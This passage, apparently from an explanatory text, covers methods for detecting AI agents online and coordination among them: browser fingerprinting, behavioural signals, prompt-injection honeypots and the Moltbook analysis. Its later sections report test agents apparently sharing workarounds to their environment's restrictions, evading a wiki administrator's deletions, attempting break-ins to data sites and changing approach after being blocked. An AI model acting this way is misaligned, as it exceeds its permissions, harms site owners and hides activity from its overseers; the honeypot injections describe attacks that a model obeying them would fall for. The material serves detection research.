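Even capable agents that can all see each other's work may fail to produce anything together. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave each of 25 language-model agents a square of 20 by 20 pixels on a shared canvas. Every agent saw the whole canvas at each step and was simply asked to observe what was happening and do something together with the others, with no set subject or score. People who use the same system often begin to copy each other. In one kindergarten session, a child drew a house, and within minutes the canvas was full of houses.

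The agents instead drew elaborate forms in their own squares and wrote sophisticated justifications for them, and the canvas as a whole remained a collage. Auber thinks the agents had no reason to simplify because they could describe a scene of any complexity, whereas people can take in only a limited amount. He adds that wordy agents benefit companies that charge for computation. The first idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test the second, and the models may simply have learned to give detailed answers.

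He then limited the number of words that agents could use to describe the canvas. An agent that could not describe it within the limit had to copy a neighbour. Nine agents under this rule began to erase the boundaries between their squares, and simpler common forms spread across the canvas. The convergence is not surprising, because copying was part of their instructions. He had also reduced the number of agents from 25 to nine, and either the new rule or the smaller group might have made a common picture easier to form.

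In the next version, Auber replaced the word limit with an additional agent that assessed the whole canvas and reported to all the others. The agents had to make the canvas hard to produce but easy to describe. Several agents together completed a scene of a cat drinking milk. This is more impressive than copying, because the parts had to fit together. However, the agents all followed the same instructions and received the same central report, and Auber does not describe a control in which the report was missing or false.

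A final version ranked the agents by how well they predicted changes to the canvas and showed the ranking to all of them. Some became leaders whom the others copied, until a new pattern began elsewhere and the leaders changed. Auber considers this hierarchy a property of the interaction, and says some agents were already copied more than others before any ranking existed. He acknowledges that the ranking may have amplified the effect, that all the agents used the same underlying model, and that he did not control for their positions on the canvas. Sessions lasted about an hour, and he presents the work as exploratory.

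The collage from the first version still shows that having enough intelligent parts does not necessarily make a network a collective. Auber's agents were far more capable than the scripts in the naming example, and they could see everything. The scripts formed a convention because their rule made each depend on the others, while Auber's agents were unconstrained and could keep drawing regardless of what their neighbours did.

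### What each intervention rules out

An experimenter who finds a pattern in a group can shuffle the records, remove communication, replace members or force one to deviate. These methods test for different things, and an outside observer can use only some of them.

| Intervention | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Use outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the records | The pattern comes only from features that the shuffle preserves | A shared cause that the shuffle also disrupts | Possible if the log distinguishes one agent from another |
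| Remove communication | The pattern depends on that channel, if it continues; a shared cause is enough without the channel, if it stops | Contact by another route, such as prices | Only for whoever controls the channel, or by chance during a failure |
| Replace members | The pattern depends on particular members or on one model | A task or rule that old and new members have in common | Mostly for the agents' operators; others can watch members come and go |
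| Force a deviation | The others ignore what the deviating agent does | Whether they follow a script or a learned strategy, and whose goal it serves | Possible for anyone who controls one participant |

Removing communication can also mislead experimenters by depriving each agent of information it needs for the task. If Riedl had switched off the "too high" and "too low" messages, his groups would have failed only because no agent could have searched for the number. Experimenters should therefore replace a channel's messages with others that are equally informative to each agent, such as real messages from a different group, instead of leaving the channel silent.

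Replacing members works best in steps. If new agents on the same model continue a pattern, the cause may be the model. If agents on several models continue it, a common task or the group's own organisation becomes a more likely cause. An experimenter can then give the newcomers a different task and see whether they still adopt the old pattern, much as the majority adopted the committed minority's.

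A forced deviation is the easiest of the active methods to use on the internet, because the observer can join the group. A seller in an online marketplace can cut its own price and see how its competitors respond. A single cut would prove little, since wholesale prices might have fallen the same day. But if the seller tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to cut its price, and competitors' prices repeatedly fall within an hour of its cuts, an outside event is an unlikely cause. This would show that competitors' prices respond to the seller's, but not whether people, scripts or AI agents set them.

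## Telling AI agents from scripts and people online

A website's owner cannot easily tell people, scripts and AI agents apart. All three can use an ordinary browser, and the owner sees only their requests and some information about the browser. Investigators therefore rely on indirect signals, such as the name a visitor gives, the properties of its software, its movements on the page and its response to text that a script could not understand.

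### Names and signatures

Browsers and other programs identify themselves in a short line of text sent with each request, but whoever writes a program can put anything in this line. Some operators now also sign their agents' requests under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which the operator keeps a secret key and the website checks each signature against a matching public key. These signatures are hard to forge, but the scheme is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that at least four of the seven agents it studied did not take part. Xu and Li (2026) also point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a valid signature identifies only whoever holds the key, and a script can use a key as easily as an agent can.

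Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes two cases of mistaken identity from the security vendor Cequence. In one, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent during a week of October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. These visits were about one and a half times as numerous as the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. Including them in the count because of their name would have made agent visits look two and a half times as common as they were.

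The other case began the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. A new stream of automated traffic appeared on a telephone company's websites and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills, checked what old phones were worth and added new devices to shopping carts. They identified themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of that browser came out, the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the new version's share of this automated traffic rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours.

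The sudden change of version is good evidence that one operator updated many browsers at once. It doesn't show that the visitors were AI agents, since scripts under one manager would have changed just as quickly. Identifying them as AI agents depends on the launch date and the range of tasks. The data also come from a vendor that hasn't published its method for deciding which agents were genuine, and they support the vendor's own advice to judge visitors by what they do.

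### What software reveals about itself

Besides the name a visitor declares, websites can check details that depend on its software and hardware. The internet address shows which network a request came from. At the start of an encrypted connection, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies between programs. Code on the page can also read the screen size, number of processor cores and many other properties through the browser.

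In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) compared these signals. They built test websites and recorded 1,383 visits by people, scripts and six AI agents in January and February 2026. They trained a program on 80% of the usable records to identify the tool behind each visit, then tested it on the rest.

| Signals used | Visits identified correctly |
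|---|---|
| Internet address and network | 59.6% |
| Start of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All of them | 99.3% |

Agents that ran on their operators' servers were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and Wang and colleagues recorded the same unusual combination on their own test site. Agents that run on a user's computer are harder to distinguish from the user because they share the user's internet address and often their browser. Inconsistencies can reveal some of these agents, for example when the browser version a program declares differs from the one the browser's own functions report.

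The 99.3% result is for tools the program had already seen. The human visits are a particularly weak comparison, because Fayolle and colleagues made them by hand from two of their own Linux computers. The program had to separate a few known configurations, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar agent among millions of different people.

Browser properties describe the machine more directly than they describe whatever is controlling it. When Wang and colleagues trained a program on these properties alone, it confused three agents with one another because they produced identical readings on the same Mac. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, was 0.82 out of 1.

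### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Wang and colleagues got much better results from behaviour on the page. They asked seven agents and 56 students to book a flight, shop and write in a forum, all on a website built for the purpose. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and the students supplied 546 recordings.

The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved along continuous paths. Some agents pasted text in one step. Others typed faster than any person could. Manus, an agent that Meta offers, averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keys. Students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. Scrolling also hinted at how an agent perceived the page. Some agents jumped directly to the element they needed, probably because they were reading the page's code, while others moved down in short bursts, as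 a program that works from screenshots would have to.

Using behaviour alone, the trained program reached an F1 of 0.999, but its training data included other visits by the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser properties raised these scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. Xu and Li report 95.8% accuracy on unseen tasks in a smaller study with 12 people, but all their tasks involved shopping, so the unseen ones may have been fairly similar to those used in training.

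Wang and colleagues' program faces a harder test with an unseen agent than with an unseen task, because it can choose only among people and the seven agents it knows. It would have to put an eighth agent in the wrong category. They did not design it to recognise new agents, and they suggest only that some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to them.

It is also unclear whether these signals come from the AI itself. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which the language model Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common browser automation tool. They first tried four detectors that could label a session only "human" or "bot". Three of these each labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. After they added "agent" as a third label, the detectors they tested identified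 every agent session with no false alarms in all 30 runs.

Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to pause for a long time while the language model worked and then take several actions quickly. That rhythm would be fairly direct evidence that a model was choosing each step. But two simpler measures, how often the mouse produced a signal and how often the pointer jumped before a click, were enough to find every agent. Playwright does not generate the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. The researchers conclude that their detector responds to "a browser-automation artifact, not evidence of agent reasoning".

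A fixed script that used Playwright would presumably leave the same traces, and the detector might well classify it as an agent. This mistake could not show up in the experiment because the "bots" were sets of numbers drawn from assumed distributions, not recordings of real scripts. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, whereas the agents filled in forms and read articles. Some of the difference between people and agents may therefore have come from the different tasks.

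### Text that only a language model would act on

A more direct method is to give the visitor something to understand. Reworr and Volkov (2024), of Palisade Research, did this in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, probably the first attempt to count AI agents among real attackers. They set up honeypots, which are decoy computers left open to attack so that researchers can watch the attackers. The decoys used ten internet addresses in several countries. Some had names that suggested government or defence work, and the researchers listed them on search engines popular with hackers.

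Each decoy contained prompt injections, passages meant to make a language model do something other than its original task. The login greeting included one, addressed to a language model, with an instruction to enter a particular command before continuing. According to another, a secret command required a key, which was the name of the first president of the United States. Visitors who complied were then asked to reveal their purpose and original instructions.

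An ordinary attack script would ignore these passages, but a curious person might follow them, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their own trials, agents running on GPT-4o usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Because most ordinary bots were just as fast as agents, a quick response suggested an agent only if the visitor had also followed the passages.

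In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 intrusion attempts. Reworr and Volkov classified eight of them, about one per million, as potential AI agents, meaning only that the attacker obeyed the hidden instruction. To count as confirmed, an attacker also had to pass the timing test. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it did not reveal its original instructions. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

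The count could also be too low. An agent that ignored the injected text would look like a script, and a slow agent would look like a person. The decoys attracted only attackers interested in one kind of remote login, so the rate is weak evidence about the rest of the internet. It also dates from 2024 and early 2025, before agents became common online.

According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind such attacks, Pasquini and colleagues introduced a similar honeypot at about the same time, containing text meant to make attacking agents sabotage themselves. Two later systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, aim to keep an agent occupied and away from real targets, and could also serve as perturbation tests. AgentSnare adds false files and services based on what the attacker has already done, while AgentTrap gives a series of false answers that build on one another.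 Other researchers have built attacking agents that skip computers they take for honeypots, which is one more reason not to treat a low count as proof that agents are rare.

Xu and Li have proposed an open version of the reading test for websites that want to admit agents and exclude scripts. Their program generates a small set of facts, writes them into a long passage and adds a question about it. The program can calculate the answer from the facts, but the visitor must work it out from the text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly. People can answer them too, so the test needs a second signal to exclude them, as the honeypot did. A correct answer shows that something understood this passage, but the visitor may still have followed a fixed script on every other page.

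Answers can sometimes reveal which model wrote them. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers sent specially written questions to applications built on language models and told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. This would help an investigator check whether many visitors act alike only because they run on the same model.

### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

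Even when an account certainly belongs to an AI agent, a person may have told the agent what to write. This became a public question in late January 2026, when Moltbook opened as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents there appeared to be debating their own consciousness, inventing a secret language and founding a religion about crustaceans. Many readers took this as a sign of emergent machine intelligence.

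Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of it. He used a feature of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Its "heartbeat" wakes an agent at set intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post fairly regularly, and that one whose owner kept stepping in would not. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

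CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, its CoV is 0.18. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 but the CoV is 1.3. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for his calculation, so 82% went unclassified. He classified 15.3% of the rest as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by people, and 29.9% as in between. He also traced six famous themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

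The measure has a serious weakness, which we can see by working out what a completely autonomous agent would score. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The average gap is 4/p hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts one in every five times it wakes has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.89 in the gaps between its posts, even with no human involved. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous.

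Moltbook also went offline during the study after a security breach. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the times he gives, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. An agent that made 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 68-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.9, so Li's method would attribute its behaviour to a person. Even a 44-hour gap would give a CoV of about 1.5. Li mentions excluding only gaps shorter than one second, so the outage probably affected the CoV of every agent that posted both before and after it. This would help explain why only 15.3% of agents looked autonomous over the whole fortnight, but 47.9% did when Li separately analysed the days just after the restart.

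Li's main check on the method has the same problem. All the agents had to log in again after the outage, and he reports that 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. He takes this to confirm that agents with active owners returned first. But agents that returned promptly had probably also posted before the outage, and the gap alone could make them look irregular. Elsewhere, Li attributes the high share of autonomous agents after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts his first explanation. His other checks don't support the method either, because posting rhythm had no significant relationship with the content of posts or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li acknowledges that he had no posts of known origin and that he worked quickly enough for errors to remain.

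The result about famous themes is weaker than it sounds, because Li could calculate a rhythm for only four of the six agents that started them. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Even a perfect measure of regularity would not distinguish an AI agent from a script that posts the same sentence every four hours.

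Better evidence of human involvement comes from sources other than rhythm. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any of them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The agents often wrote about "my human" because the site's own instructions suggested the topic. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the first part of his study, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. He attributes the four to one operator, although their comments varied more than other agents' did.

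These findings mean we can't assume that anything on Moltbook was spontaneous, but they don't rule out that some of it was. Studies of whether the agents formed a real society have reached different conclusions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the site's overall content soon stabilized, but individual agents hardly adapted to one another or to feedback, and no agent kept its influence for long. This fits Li's finding that when one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment only about 1% of the time. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), by contrast, cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that received upvotes, and other studies reporting that coordinated swarms stole the keys that control accounts.

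The findings about upvotes may be compatible. If agents that write unpopular posts stop posting and new ones arrive, the site will move towards popular content even if no agent changes its style. Li found that 75% of the agents he had first classified as autonomous posted nothing in the later part of his study, so turnover was high enough to matter. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same agents over time and compare those that received upvotes with similar ones that did not. Reports of coordinated theft are more interesting as evidence of collective structure, but one person could have directed it, because Moltbook let people control hundreds of agents.

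### When the thing sought is rare

As with the rare bursts of requests, the value of an alarm from any of these detectors depends on the base rate. Let b be the share of sessions that are of the kind sought, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

b × s ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose a detector catches 99% of target sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If one session in 100,000 is a target, ten million sessions will produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The same detector works very well when target sessions are common.

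| Sessions of the kind sought | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A shop trying to identify AI agents among its visitors may be near the top of the table by now. Cequence counted 281,627 agent visits in one sample from mid-October 2026, and 85% of them were only reading pages or comparing products. Someone looking for an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it, or for members of a collective agent, is probably near the bottom of the table or below it. A false-positive rate of one in a million would have been enough to produce all eight honeypot detections, even if no AI agents had visited.

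Error rates that low are hard to establish. If a detector makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Wang and colleagues' best program made no mistakes, but its test set contained only about 109 human recordings, so its true false alarm rate could be almost 3%. It could be even higher, because the same 56 students supplied all the recordings, which were therefore not fully independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent sessions without an error, and showing that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000.

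Investigators can reduce false alarms by running a second test on the sessions that the first one flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 98 real cases and about ten false alarms would remain from the ten million sessions, so 91% of the alarms would be correct. But mistakes often have a common cause. A person who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse leaves no pointer track on any visit, so repeating a pointer test would flag them again. A reading test would be a better second step, because it depends on a different property of the visitor.

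## Telling coordinated agents from parallel ones on the open web

An investigator who is confident that a hundred visitors are AI agents still has to find out whether they are in contact with each other. A fleet of agents working separately can look very much like a coordinated swarm if they are copies of one model with the same task. In 2026, researchers outside the AI companies used only public traces to study three groups of agents. They concluded that the first group was a swarm and the third a fleet, and they linked much of the second group's activity to the first group.

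### Messages on a German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on DseWiki and a few similar sites. The agents began by posting lists of links in late May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly in early July.

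The posts suggest that each agent had to answer a series of timed questions, usually five, by looking up statistics online. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a long break, but only about a minute for a later question. An agent that knew the next question early could look up the answer during the break. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they had good reason to ask one another.

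Many agents asked others for help. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a post on a technology company's blog, quotes one whose questions had covered Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan and West Virginia, and which asked any agent further along the same sequence to add the states that followed. Others pooled answers or shared ways around the restrictions of their test environment. Fourteen minutes after one agent posted such a workaround, another reported that it had worked.

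The wiki's administrator unintentionally ran a perturbation test by deleting the agents' pages. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would survive longer, and posted a notice telling others where to look. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that, at the peak, the administrator was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

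Von Arx and her colleagues counted more than 3,700 names, but that count is only a rough guide to the number of agents. The agents chose their own names, usually from words in their task and the date they had been given. One agent could have used several names, and two agents with the same task and date could have chosen the same one. Agents that read the wiki without posting left no name.

It is harder to show that agents read each other's posts than that they wrote their own. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, and the investigators saw 380,901 requests from such addresses in June alone. Only about 17,000 of these would be explained by every author checking its own page once after each edit. But one agent can reload a page many times while it waits for an answer, so the investigators can't tell from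 the requests how many agents read each other's posts. The replies are much better evidence because they respond to something specific that another agent wrote.

One message is hard to explain by its author's own task. As noze quotes it, an agent warned that a session would probably end after the fifth answer and told others to post the fifth question to the wiki before answering, within 13 seconds. An agent that followed this advice would use some of its own time to help later agents and could expect nothing in return. This might suggest that the group had a goal of its own, or the agents may have picked up the habit from human forums in their training data, where people post solutions for strangers. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could test whether agents still post when no later agent will receive the same questions.

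### Whose agents they were

The investigators had to infer who ran the agents from indirect evidence. In the Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter explain that the posts' superhuman speed and narrow focus on technical questions suggested they came from AI agents in testing. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. On DseWiki, 98.5% of the edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. On 21 June, visitors with addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters began reading the wiki, and the posts stopped the next day.

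Anyone can choose a name or rent space on Azure, so the visits and the sudden stop were the strongest evidence in this case. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described the incident as misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions. The confirmation rules out a hoax by people posing as agents, which had been a reasonable suspicion after Moltbook, but it doesn't establish why the agents cooperated. noze maintains that nothing in their instructions mentioned other agents, but no outsider had seen those instructions. OpenAI's use of "misalignment" supports noze's view only indirectly.

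We also can't infer that agents were in contact just because thousands of them ended up on the same obscure wiki. noze compares the wiki to a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a meeting place that people choose independently because each expects the others to find it obvious. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training, in which case new agents would have been able to find it from the start. An agent may also have told others about it through another channel.

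The search for the agents accidentally produced some evidence for the focal-point explanation. According to Willison, Von Arx and her colleagues asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, what kinds of site agents might be able to write to. Its second suggestion among wikis was the software behind DseWiki and related wikis. Kimi K3 had no contact with the agents, so a language model can evidently come up with this kind of site on its own. This doesn't explain why the agents chose one particular wiki, since many others run on similar software.

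Other volunteers soon searched for more meeting places. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, one of them gave the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. His group traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, although most finds were small and many lacked independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* counts between 18 and 23 sites, linked by identical strings of data, similar usernames, matching times and the same obscure questions. We would expect separate copies of one model to produce similar names and questions, so these similarities help to identify the agents but do not show that those on one site knew about those on another.

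### Scans that stopped on the same day

The website urlquery.net checks suspicious links by opening them in a remote browser, and it publishes a record of each scan. Agents can also use it to reach pages they cannot open directly. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. Most appeared to come from ordinary searches for data, but some agents also tried, apparently without success, to break into the sites of three public data providers. The company Asymmetric Security later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more sites, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*.

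Cable and colleagues linked many of the scans to the wiki agents because they had the same targets, similar methods and overlapping dates. The scans also collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. An unrelated stream of scans that collapsed on a random day between mid-April and mid-September would have had about a 1 in 150 chance of doing so on that day. A failure at a cloud provider could have stopped two unrelated groups at once, but it would not explain why both wanted the same data.

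The matching dates are evidence that the agents had a common operator, but not that they communicated, because a company that shuts down a fleet stops all its agents at once whether or not they were in contact. Someone with only the urlquery records would have had little reason to call these agents a swarm. The best evidence that they exchanged information was on the wiki.

The scans are better evidence that the agents pursued goals. On 6 March, an unidentified person or program tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The first attempt was a direct request. When that failed, the next went through another web service, and the last used a small program written for the purpose. A program written to get one set of figures from one site is hard to prepare in advance, although a script could contain a list of alternatives to try in order. Similar programs later appeared in thousands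 of scans with many different targets.

Cable and colleagues are less confident about the scans from November 2025, which were bursts of attempts to find old theme-park statistics and Thai government data at various addresses. A script working through a list of likely addresses would leave the same record, as would a patient person. The main reason to connect the scans with the later agents is that the agents looked for data in the same places.

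The agents' methods became more elaborate between November and May. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to get around restrictions over one or more training runs, but say their evidence is consistent with this and doesn't prove it. Harder tasks would produce the same trend, and so would a newer, more capable model that had learned nothing from the earlier attempts.

### A fleet that asked about zoo gates

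The third group used urlquery to collect information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The agents looked up what share of Amap's users arrived at each entrance of a park, museum, zoo or hospital. At Chengdu Zoo, for example, 71% used the north gate. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* describes a preliminary report by Swarmchasers, the same volunteer group that had looked for more wikis. By 4 October, Swarmchasers had found 2,048 scans covering 216 places, almost all of them from that day.

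Each run dealt with a single place. On the busiest day, four to eight runs were usually active at once, with a peak of 14, though the researchers said a few fast agents could have produced that peak. They found no sign on urlquery that the runs had coordinated, and therefore preferred "fleet" to "swarm", as quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Дослідники в США відстежують китайський «флот агентів» зі штучним інтелектом*.

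Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports 428 distinct pieces of code from the agents, which makes a single fixed script unlikely. Small differences would be weak evidence, since a script can insert a random number into each request, as the agents did to avoid receiving stored copies of pages. The agents also changed their approach after Amap blocked them, which is stronger evidence against a fixed script.

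The agents did not identify themselves reliably. In the preliminary data, 211 scans carried the label "claude", the name of Anthropic's models, but the researchers thought the code looked more like the work of Chinese models. When they asked Hy3, one of Tencent's models, what it was, it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 attempts. On the German wiki, names that referred to OpenAI did identify the right company, but confirming this required other evidence.

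The agents' connections led to Tencent's cloud service in Hong Kong and to an intermediary server whose name suggested Tencent's Hunyuan models. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) notes that other companies can rent that cloud and that whoever runs the server can choose its name. Tencent later acknowledged the agents. It said it had been using them to evaluate other companies' models and that its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. Tencent could see more than the outside researchers, but it also had an interest in finding no deliberate targeting or coordination.

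TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that nearly half of 2,372 scans up to 4 October ended on an empty Amap page or a login prompt, and almost a quarter on a blank tab. If each of 200 successive isolated runs has a 5% chance of finding a way to the data, about ten will succeed, spread across the whole period. If the runs share what they find, the first success will come at about the 20th run on average, and nearly all of the remaining 180 can then copy it. The high failure rate therefore fits parallel agents better than coordinated ones. The evidence would be stronger if someone showed that later runs started out no better than earlier ones, because coordinated agents also fail often when none of them has found a method that works.

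### Shared cause or contact

| | German wiki | urlquery scans | Amap requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July 2026 | November 2025 to September 2026 | 28 September to 8 October 2026 |
| Public record | About 18,000 posts | About 30,000 scans | More than 2,600 attempts |
| Main evidence of a common operator | Visits from OpenAI's addresses, then a sudden stop | Same targets and methods as the wiki agents; collapse on the same day | Network addresses and a server's name |
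| Main evidence of contact | Requests, replies and a notice about a backup page | The link to the wiki agents | None found |

In all three cases, a common model and a common task explain much of what the agents did. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in computer security, told CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* that a swarm "divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent, and changes approach" when it is blocked. This describes a swarm well but is a poor test for one, because agents that aren't coordinating can do the same things. A single capable agent changes its approach when it fails. A note is evidence of contact only if another agent reads it. The Amap runs each handled a different place, but whoever set the task had probably divided the work that way.

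Division of labour is better evidence of coordination when the agents adjust it among themselves. For example, one agent might announce that it will take the first half of a list, and another might then start in the middle. If the first agent stopped and a third took over its half, that would suggest the agents were following each other's progress. A central program could also have reassigned the work, so the investigator would still need to find the announcement or show that the third agent had no other way to learn which half was free.

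The most convincing evidence of coordination is information that only another agent could have supplied. Suppose an agent on the German wiki has answered questions about four American states and correctly names the fifth before the question arrives. One agent has a 1 in 46 chance of guessing correctly, but ten in a row are very unlikely to do so. An agent could also know the next state without reading anyone's message if it had worked out the random-number generator behind the order of the questions, which noze reports some agents tried to do.

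Swarmchasers used the same reasoning to trace the Amap requests to their source. The agents sent their results to online inboxes, and one inbox received a request one second after it was created, 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public. Only the system that created the inbox could have had the address by then, so the request must have come from that system.

Everything depends on how likely an isolated copy would be to do the same thing. The evidence for contact is the ratio

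P(trace | contact) ÷ P(trace | same model and task, no contact)

Shared behaviour is evidence of contact between agents only if it is more likely with contact than without it. A visit to a well-known source of statistics is likely either way, so it barely favours contact. Isolated agents would almost never produce the same long random string, but names and phrases that look arbitrary to us may come naturally to a model. An investigator could measure how often isolated agents produce them by giving the task to 1,000 isolated copies. If 300 of them named themselves "OpenAIResearcher", sharing that name would favour contact by at most about three to one. If none of them produced a certain page name, we could be 95% confident that an isolated copy does so less than about 0.3% of the time. If contact would make that page name almost certain, its appearance would then favour contact by more than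 300 to one.

The "ZZZ" at the start of the backup page's name would probably do badly in this test, because it is an obvious way to put something at the end of an alphabetical list. The full name, "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive", would do better. The outside investigators could not run the test properly because they had neither the model nor its exact instructions, but they could use a public model from the same company as an approximation.

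### Tests for coordinated accounts

Social media researchers have faced a similar problem for longer, since people and companies run groups of accounts made to look independent. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021), Diogo Pacheco and colleagues link accounts that share unusual behaviour, such as posting the same images, using the same hashtags in the same order or repeating the same posts. They remove the weaker links and examine the groups that remain.

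Two accounts will share some behaviour by chance, so these methods also need a null model. Suppose 10,000 links are in circulation and each of two accounts posts 50 of them. If they choose at random, the expected overlap is

50 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.25 links

and the chance of five or more in common is about 1 in 220,000. But if both accounts belong to fans of the same football club, they may be choosing from only 200 links. The expected overlap is then 50 × 50 ÷ 200 = 12.5, and five links in common would be surprisingly few. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving less weight to popular items or by comparing accounts with others that have the same interests.

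Copies of one model working on the same task can behave very similarly without communicating. The right comparison for them is another set of copies with the same task and no contact with each other. Ordinary users of a website are a very poor substitute, so a method that works well on human accounts could report coordination whenever it encountered copies working in parallel.

The two kinds of investigation also have different goals. A social media company usually wants to know whether one person or organisation secretly runs many accounts. Finding such a shared cause answers the company's question even if the accounts never exchange a message, but someone looking for a swarm has to treat the same finding as a possible false alarm.

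Similarity may also become a less reliable sign of common control. Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* describes a January 2026 commentary in *Science* warning that swarms of AI agents could give each account a lasting personality and adapt it to the community it joins. Older bots often repeated the same message. A test based on shared phrases may miss agents that deliberately write differently from one another, although the replies or plans they exchange would still be evidence if anyone could read them.

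### Planting information

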